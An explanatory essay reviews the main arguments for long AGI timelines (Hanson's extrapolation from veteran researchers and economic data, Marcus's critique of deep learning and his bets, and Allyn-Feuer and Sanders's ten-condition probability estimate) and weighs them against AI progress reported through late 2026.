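# Long AGI timelines: the arguments and how they have fared

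## What do the skeptics forecast, and what did Robin Hanson infer from past progress?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and even more about when it will arrive. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years. The economist William Nordhaus thought transformative AI might be more than a century off. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. It gives a date for a stated capability or effect. The date is often a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after it.

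Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the details of the present case, such as how today's models work, what they get wrong, and how many chips the world can make. Those who take the outside view set these details aside and base their forecast on how long comparable things took in the past.

People who expect a long wait use both. The latest date below comes from the economist Robin Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine's round-up of expert guesses from about 2022. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, argued from economics and computing power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor again argued that AI will spread at the pace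 of earlier technologies, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

| Skeptic | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | AI that matches or exceeds most people in every intellectual domain | Median of roughly 2150 |
| Marcus | AGI | Not by the end of 2029 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Transformative AGI: AI deployed at scale that does nearly all valuable tasks, physical ones included, at human cost or less | 0.4% chance by 2043 |
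| Erdil (April 2025) | Remote work automation: AI able to do every job that a person can do from a computer at home | Median of about 20 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic effects | Decades; no date for AGI |

These forecasts concern different events, so one can be wrong while another is right. AGI in 2031 would be consistent with Marcus's forecast but not with Hanson's. It might also be largely consistent with Narayanan's view. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

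### Asking the veterans

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012 he returned to UAI, a conference on probability in AI, and tried to judge how far the field had progressed. The demo that impressed him most wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of the sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his corner of AI had come 5 to 10% of the way from where it stood twenty years earlier to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other twenty-year veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

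Over the next five years, Hanson asked specialists he met at talks and workshops the same questions: what share of the distance to human level their subfield had covered in the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up.

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
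| Wendy Hall (2013) | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
| Boi Faltings (2013) | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years before | No answer |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| Timothy Meese (2014) | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing |
| Francesca Rossi (2015) | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing |
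| Margaret Boden (2015) | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| David Kelley (2015) | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up, last 2–3 years only |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Language | 10% | Speeding up, last 5 years |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Constraint satisfaction | From human level to beyond it | No answer |
| Jeff Legault (2016) | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up, last 5 years only |
| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | No answer |

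(Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable.)

Hanson insisted that people assess progress in their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. With hindsight, anyone can define a field to include only the work that succeeded, and a survey of fields defined that way would find great progress in all of them.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, so 20/*f* − 20 years remain. That leaves 180 years at 10% and 380 at 5%. Cardie's 20% leaves 80 years, while Dollar's answer for grasping leaves a minimum of almost 2,000. Hanson himself concluded only that, at current rates of progress, there was at least a century to go, and maybe a great many.

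In 2020 the forecasting project AI Impacts applied the same calculation to Hanson's survey and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's group, which is the result for an answer of 5% given in 2012. The median for the 2016 respondents was 36 years, about a tenth as long.

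Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from respondents with less than ten years in their field imply 24 years, while answers from those with ten or more imply 86. Hanson had asked AI Impacts to look separately at people with at least twenty years of experience, and the answers from those eight people imply 142. Veterans may judge progress better because they have watched many demos come and go, while newcomers may overrate the period they saw. The same pattern would also appear if progress had sped up, because a veteran's average includes the slow early years and a newcomer's does not. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress had sped up.

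### What a straight line assumes

Hanson's sample was about fifteen people he happened to meet, and their answers are hard to reconcile. Faltings and Kautz said constraint satisfaction had passed human level, while Rossi, an expert in what sounds like nearly the same subject, said 10%. Kautz's figure for language was half of Cardie's.

The answers about pace are more telling than the percentages. In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, four of the nine people who commented on pace saw acceleration. Nobody reported it in 2012, but all three who commented from mid-2015 on did, and they placed it within the previous five years or less, when deep learning took off. So Hanson's own informants were telling him that the rate of progress had changed, while his estimate of centuries assumes a constant rate.

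Hanson's "five percent of the way" is also meaningful only if progress comes in units of equal size, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such units. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. This objection also applies to people who draw exponential curves, but Hanson's forecast depends heavily on equal units because the percentage is its only input.

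Measuring exponential growth on a linear scale can make the remaining wait look far too long. At 10% interest, one dollar takes about 217 years to become a billion dollars, and only 24 more to become ten billion. An owner who judged the account a tenth of the way there at one billion, and extrapolated in a straight line, would expect to wait nearly two thousand more years. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says he made a small version of this mistake by not fully appreciating that, on a steady exponential trend, a benchmark's rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as its rise from 10% to 20%.

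AI research resembles the bank account because its inputs compound. Over the decades in question, the price of computing fell about tenfold every 7.7 years, so any progress the veterans saw came while computing power was multiplying. Extending that progress in a straight line assumes that computing power keeps multiplying. If it did so for 372 years, and budgets grew with the world economy at 3.5% a year, the largest training run in 2392 would use some 10^53 times as much computing as the largest in 2020. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took around 10^23 FLOP to train (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), so the 2392 run would take around 10^76. Biological evolution produced human brains with vastly less computation, and all the energy that has ever reached the Earth could not power that much on conventional hardware, even at the limit set by thermodynamics.

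At least one of the premises must be wrong. The most likely candidate is the idea that each twentyfold or thousandfold increase in computing yields the same few percent. If the share covered rises faster as the inputs multiply, the extrapolation would be badly wrong even if the veterans were right about the past.

A defender can reply that no amount of computing power would have helped without new ideas. This reply is harder for Hanson to make than for most, because he has suggested that decent ideas for algorithms are always plentiful and that the main constraint is hardware fast enough to try them. Shorter extrapolations have a related problem. The 36-year figure also depends on growth that has to slow, because spending on the largest models has grown far faster than the economy, and no budget can keep that up for thirty years.

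### The surveyed fields in 2026

Hanson's rule about old definitions makes parts of the survey easy to check. In the 1990s, researchers thought of language as parsing, translation, summarizing, and answering questions about a text. At Cardie's rate the field would reach human level in 2093, and at Kautz's in 2196. By 2023, however, it was already hard to come up with a task of this kind at which the best models did worse than people. The models reached that level through a method that few language specialists of the 1990s were working on. As Wright (2026) recounts, today's models start training with nothing like a dictionary and pick up the meanings of words while learning to predict the next word. The veterans in the survey may have judged quite well how far their own methods were from human level.

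Researchers in Mitchell's field, analogical reasoning, used puzzles with strings of letters (if *abc* turns into *abd*, what does *ijk* turn into?). OpenAI's models could solve most of these several years ago, though the projected schedule ran to 2392. Letter strings are a small part of what people do with analogies, so a stricter test would require more. Robotic grasping is the hardest of the three to score. Two thousand years looks indefensible, and Dollar himself had noticed acceleration, but robots' hands still lag far behind language models, and the low estimates for physical skills look more reasonable than the ones for language.

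Hanson's forecast required human level in most subfields, so a defender could point to the ones still lagging. But a single method advanced translation, question answering, analogy and much of knowledge representation together, and a survey that treats each field separately does not account for that.

### Booms, lumps and the job market

By 2019 Hanson had added an argument against expecting a sudden breakthrough, based on how "lumpy" innovation is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview of 5 September that year, he still put AI at least a century away. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it comes from one big discovery that could happen at any time, the chance is one in 200 every year, which is high enough to start worrying now. If it comes from thousands of small improvements, it will take about two centuries, and the chance of it arriving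 next year is close to zero.

Hanson thought the evidence suggested that progress comes mostly through small improvements. In every academic field, citations are spread over many papers, and the few most-cited papers get a fairly small share. The record for the best locomotive rose gradually from about 1800, with few great leaps. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was an unusually large advance, but he thought it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. Deep learning's progress since then is partly at odds with his view. It came over years and through many small steps, as he would expect, but one general approach drove progress in many fields at once.

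Hanson also trusted his veterans over surveys that ask directly for a date, because he argued that people who think about distant things in the abstract become overconfident in simple theories and forget the messy details. Researchers who say that computers will do nearly everything in 40 or 50 years give a date perhaps twice as far off when asked when most people will lose their jobs. This inconsistency does show that direct forecasts are unreliable, but it doesn't show whether they are too early or too late.

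Hanson bases his median of 2150 on what the world economy pays for. In his ranking, it pays by far the most for people, then for machines in general, then for computers, and far less for AI. He wrote in about 2022 that AI's share was very low and rising very slowly, and that the time to worry would come once it was high. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He also thought emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. Once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a worker, he expects the world economy to double every few months; it now takes about fifteen years to double.

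Hanson makes his economic argument most fully in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post from about 2025 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. GPT here means general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, such as steam or electricity. Hanson counts earlier booms in automation and share prices that ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he joined one of them as a young man, "gullibly swallowing the hype". He expects the present boom to end the same way and AI to take decades to have big effects, because firms must reorganize before they gain much. The economist Andrew McAfee holds that AI will go faster, since it spreads over the internet and people can use it in plain language. Hanson answers that adding economic value takes a lot more than that. He names GDP growth and workforce participation as the statistics that would change his mind.

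Hanson had already looked for such an effect. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. That December, he argued in Overcoming Bias' *Automation* that revolutions grow from precursors, so a coming one should already be visible in how much automation there is and which jobs get it. In 2020 he reported in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* that the kinds of job more likely to be automated had not changed at all. The overall level of automation showed no net change either, though shifts in how people use words like "automated" might hide one. In 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly found little sign of faster job loss in the occupations that writers on automation often cite.

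The study was a good rebuttal to what politicians and consultants were claiming in 2019, but its data stop before the first popular chatbot. Newer evidence still tends to support Hanson. In August 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), although he does expect entry-level jobs to suffer. But such a test is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because employment figures would look the same if AGI were a century away or if it were two years away and firms had barely begun to use its predecessors.

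### The record since

The most-cited measure of capability itself is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a stricter version at 80%. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, mostly in software, with a doubling about every 3.6 months.

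Even people close to the work have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that in January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

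A straight line on this scale, which counts doublings, goes from 27 hours to a full working year of about 2,000 hours in under two years, while Hanson's straight line on his scale takes centuries. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale, and METR's has its own faults, since its main figures come from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* locates the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not be general.

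Horizons are much shorter on office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, however, even a 40-fold overestimate means a delay of only about nineteen months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

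In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts covering the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem.

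Superforecasters had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. On Hanson's pay test, this revenue is still less than a tenth of one percent of the world economy, so AI's share remains as low as he said, but it is no longer "rising very slowly". Most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

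## Is Gary Marcus right that deep learning lacks something scaling cannot supply?

Hanson extrapolated mostly from the speed of past progress, whereas Marcus starts from how the systems work. Marcus argues that neural networks have a weakness that scaling will not fix. Scaling means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

### How a network turned 15 into 14

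A neural network learns from examples by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the right answers. It tends to do well on new cases that resemble the examples and badly on cases that don't. Researchers call success on unfamiliar cases out-of-distribution generalization.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, illustrated the problem with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, with one input and one output per digit, using only even numbers. The trained networks correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones, outputting 14 when given 15, for example.

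In binary, every even number ends in 0, so the last output digit was 0 in every training example, and the network learned to always output 0 there. Given 15 (1111), it therefore answered 14 (1110). Each output has its own connections, so learning to copy the other digits didn't teach the network to copy the last one. Adding layers didn't help. A person who saw the same examples would infer that the rule is to copy the input, and would get 15 right.

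Adding odd numbers to the training data would fix this failure, but a network that had seen only numbers below 16 would then have the same trouble with the digit that stands for 16. More data widens the range of numbers the network can handle, but that range stays limited, while the rule *f(x) = x* works for any number because *x* can stand for any number. Marcus concluded that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, rules that operate on them, and knowledge of how the world works. He didn't want to abandon deep learning, which he called "a power screwdriver" that needs to be used with other tools.

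Larger systems of the time had similar problems. When researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus criticized the case for scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). OpenAI researchers had found that language models got steadily better at predicting words as they grew. Marcus replied that predicting words is not understanding them, and that the trend could stop. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. He favored neurosymbolic AI, which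 combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or code.

Current chatbots easily handle the juice story and the 2018 question of whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. This doesn't refute Marcus's argument, which allows that more data can fix the known failures while new ones appear further from the training data. But that makes the argument hard to test, since Marcus never said where failures would begin after another thousandfold increase in scale.

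### Three claims that come apart

Marcus claims that scaling alone will not reach AGI, that current models are unreliable, and that AGI is not near. People often conflate these three claims, and Marcus sometimes encourages this. For example, *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) goes from failures on unfamiliar data to the conclusion in its title within a few lines.

If current models are unreliable, then AGI has not arrived, at least on Marcus's definition, which requires reliability comparable to a person's. But scaling might still make them reliable. Even if scaling alone is not enough, AGI could be near, because someone might soon add what is missing. Marcus's case for a long wait therefore needs a further premise about how slowly people will find the missing parts. He supplied one in a 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, where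 he wrote that seven years might well be too short to invent the tools and bring them from the lab into production. This is a guess about the pace of engineering, and the experiment with even numbers is not evidence for or against it.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. That is the easiest of the three claims to defend. Developers did add to their language models, for example by training them on problems with checkable answers and letting them run code. But they did so within about three years, which weakens the case that the missing parts would take a long time.

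### Does the mathematics of 2026 vindicate Marcus?

Marcus reads many of these additions as neurosymbolic AI. You On AI's *Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that systems with added reasoning steps and tools "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". By 2022 he already counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves, so he didn't change his definition to fit the newer systems. The rival reading is that neural networks learned to reason, and that they use code much as a mathematician uses a calculator. One way to choose between them is to look at what a network can do without the symbolic part.

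In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a rescaled grid does slightly better. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat those grids by much. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, which is more than the conjecture allows once *n* is large enough. It built them by replacing the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones that have richer symmetries. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

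According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or given extra machinery to search through proof strategies. The announcement mentions no proof checker, and outside mathematicians verified the argument.

A few months earlier, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AI's solutions to other Erdős problems mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. The second point does not hold for the unit distance problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep, and most people in the field had thought about it. The first point is partly right, because specialists in number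 theory already knew the tools. But nobody had expected those tools to matter for this question, and much of human mathematics also consists of using known tools in unexpected places.

A model that reasons in writing is manipulating symbols, as Marcus could reply. But the model is a neural network that learned to do this from data, and he has argued since 1997 that such networks need the rules built in. On this evidence, the strong version of his claim looks wrong.

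The autumn's results are more favorable to Marcus. On 6 October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed logical rules. So at least a fifth of the 372 were full solutions without a certificate, and Lean was evidently not essential for finding a proof. But Lean did make the results more dependable. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates but none that had them.

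Aaronson wrote on 20 November, the day the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Alpöge worked with models from Anthropic, and the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it brought AGI. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

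He is right about the guidance and the tools. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while models like Claude also write software and answer questions about nearly anything. In Alpöge's case, the specialized part was the checker.

### From checkable problems to messy ones

This leads to a better argument for Marcus than the one about even numbers. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. Developers use these checks in training, where a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and successful approaches become more likely. Nobody can score millions of business negotiations this way. Fast progress on checkable problems may therefore be a poor guide to progress on the rest of human work.

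After the October release, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no wider value. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell which. OpenAI had argued in May that a model able to keep a long argument coherent would also be useful in biology and engineering. That is plausible, and the unit distance result shows that success in mathematics doesn't require a specialized model. But that result is still in mathematics, and METR has found that models do much worse at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments.

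Running a small business is a fair test of how well an AI handles messy work. In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details. It could hire staff and order supplies. Human baristas did the physical work and took its instructions over Slack, a messaging service.

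The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It handled the daily routine less well. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its budget.

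Some of that money went on setting up, and without a similar café under a human manager it's hard to say how much of the loss the agent caused. The ordering mistakes are more informative. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that they happened because the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of that text. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar lapse at a shop Andon Labs runs in San Francisco, where the AI manager forgot the lateness policy it had written and later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

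These failures support Marcus's claim that current models are unreliable, but not his usual explanation. Ordering napkins is a very familiar task. The agent failed because it lost track of its own past decisions, and an ordinary stock database would help with that. A database is a symbolic tool, so Marcus could count this fix as evidence for hybrids. But the fix would be quick, so it gives no reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

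### The bets

Marcus has staked money on his views. In the 2022 letter to Elon Musk, he adapted five predictions from work with Davis. In 2029, he wrote, AI will not be able to:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
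- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 and to concede if AI managed three of the five tasks. A week later, other backers had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied. In 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system would have to do all three.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took up a bet with Marcus on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, none of them physical. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At these odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning to consider the bet fair. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers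 may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Open; little direct evidence |
| Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot and motives | Open; little direct evidence |
| Write biographies and obituaries up to *New York Times* standards, with no invented facts | Open; one unsupported claim could sink an entry |
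| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Open; the NetHack contest of 2021 is too old to help |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; software can check that a case exists, but not whether a brief persuades |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partial; the Riemann proof is far longer, but an expert guided it and Lean caught the errors |
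| Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | Open; a matter of the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | Open; a matter of the judges' taste |
| Make Nobel-caliber, paradigm-shifting discoveries almost unaided | Strong in mathematics; Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the field's top prize |
| Turn proofs from the literature into a checkable form | Probably feasible, given the October certificates; the agreed test requires 20 successes on 20 papers |

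Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges find no AI book worthy of a Pulitzer and no AI screenplay worthy of an Oscar, AI has to do all the others, including the obituaries and the legal briefs. AI's progress in mathematics has probably settled one of the hardest tasks in his favor, and perhaps two, but the bet may well depend on whether AI can write an obituary without making anything up.

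Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They also gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's own forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

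Marcus has not softened his view since. In November he admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that high valuations of AI companies had lasted much longer than he expected, but he still blamed unreliable models for the poor returns that many firms report. In December he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He could easily be right about that and still lose on the 2029 terms. If one system can already formalize proofs, it needs to complete only two of the other four tasks (the film, the novel, the code and the kitchen) in the next three years.

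## Will machine labour soon be cheap and plentiful enough to replace human work?

A machine that could do everything on Marcus's lists would change little if it cost thousands of dollars an hour to run, or if the world had only enough chips for a few thousand copies. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a doctorate in applied physics, expected such limits to last until at least 2043. Erdil expected them to last until about 2045, even for work that needs no robots.

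### Ten conditions for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, capped "human cost" in their definition of transformative AGI at $25 an hour, including the cost of robot bodies. They listed ten conditions that must be met and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
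| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Self-driving and radiology took far longer than experts predicted |
| AGIs learn faster than people do | 40% | People need decades of trial and feedback to learn skilled work |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Chips are far less efficient than brains |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | The world might need 40 million new ones a year |
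| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | New chip factories take three to five years to build |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments react to lost jobs and security threats |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI might advise people to slow down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan would stop most AI chip production |
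| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Biotechnology makes engineered viruses easier |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | Investment dries up |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The running cost lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of it on the human brain. A common estimate assumes that the brain's 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons) each pass on about one signal a second, and counts one FLOP per signal, which gives 10^15 FLOP per second. They thought this was much too low. Researchers had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single brain cell, which multiplies the estimate by 1,000. A cell also has about 100 chances a second to fire, even if it rarely does, which multiplies it by another 100. They settled on 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second.

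In 2023 an H100, Nvidia's best AI chip, did about 10^15 useful FLOP per second and might rent for $2.50 an hour in bulk. Matching a brain would take between 100,000 and a million of them, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The cost therefore had to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000.

They expected hardware to supply one or two of the five. Nvidia's chips had been giving about 27% more computing per dollar each year, which compounds to roughly 38-fold over fifteen years. The rest would have to come from AGI needing less computing than a brain, and they admitted that nobody knows how much it will need. So they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to 100,000 brains. Combining this with their hardware forecast gave a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour.

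The 16% depends partly on rounding. Three of the combinations, with a combined probability of almost 10%, come out at almost exactly $25 and count as failures in the calculation. Counting them as successes would raise the chance of meeting this condition to about a quarter.

### What happens when the numbers change

The brain now looks like a poor guide to what AI costs. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At the 2023 estimate, $2,400 would buy enough computing to match one brain for about 35 seconds. Yet OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours.

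Prices have also fallen much faster than hardware has improved. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold drop would take four and a half years. The estimate covers only what AI can already do, so it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, but it suggests that if AGI is expensive at first, its price would fall quickly.

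If the first three conditions are given probabilities of 95, 90 and 90% instead of 60, 40 and 16%, the overall probability rises twentyfold, but only to about 8%. Even if all the technical conditions were certain to be met, the five possible derailments would limit it to 38%.

But if the other figures rise, the derailment risks should fall. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose them for an AGI that arrives shortly before 2043, and they advised anyone who expects it within five or ten years to reduce them substantially. A war in 2038 can't delay an AGI built in 2033. Halving each derailment risk, on top of the other changes, gives between 13 and 14%.

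The answer is that low because of robots and factories, and here the two authors' caution still looks reasonable. They estimated that to do a tenth of the world's work, AGI would need between 300,000 and 30 million wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), with each chip a hundred times better than an H100. In early 2023, Nvidia was using roughly 20,000 wafers a year for its main AI chips. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the world's computing capacity for AI is tripling every year, but that the number of machines that can print the most advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the rent for an H100, by then a four-year-old design, rose by half.

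### Is a chain of ten conditions a trick?

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps gives a small number, so critics of the paper mostly objected to that method. One problem is that the steps overlap. Even a clumsy algorithm might work with enough computing power, and a better algorithm is largely one that needs less of it. The same doubts about software therefore lower the odds of inventing the algorithms, of running them cheaply, and of making enough chips for them.

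Strength in one condition can also make up for weakness in another. A very capable AI could get useful work out of a mediocre robot, and if each chip does more, the world needs fewer of them. If AI first learned to do research, it could help with the robots, the chips and its own training, so several of the conditions would be met or missed together.

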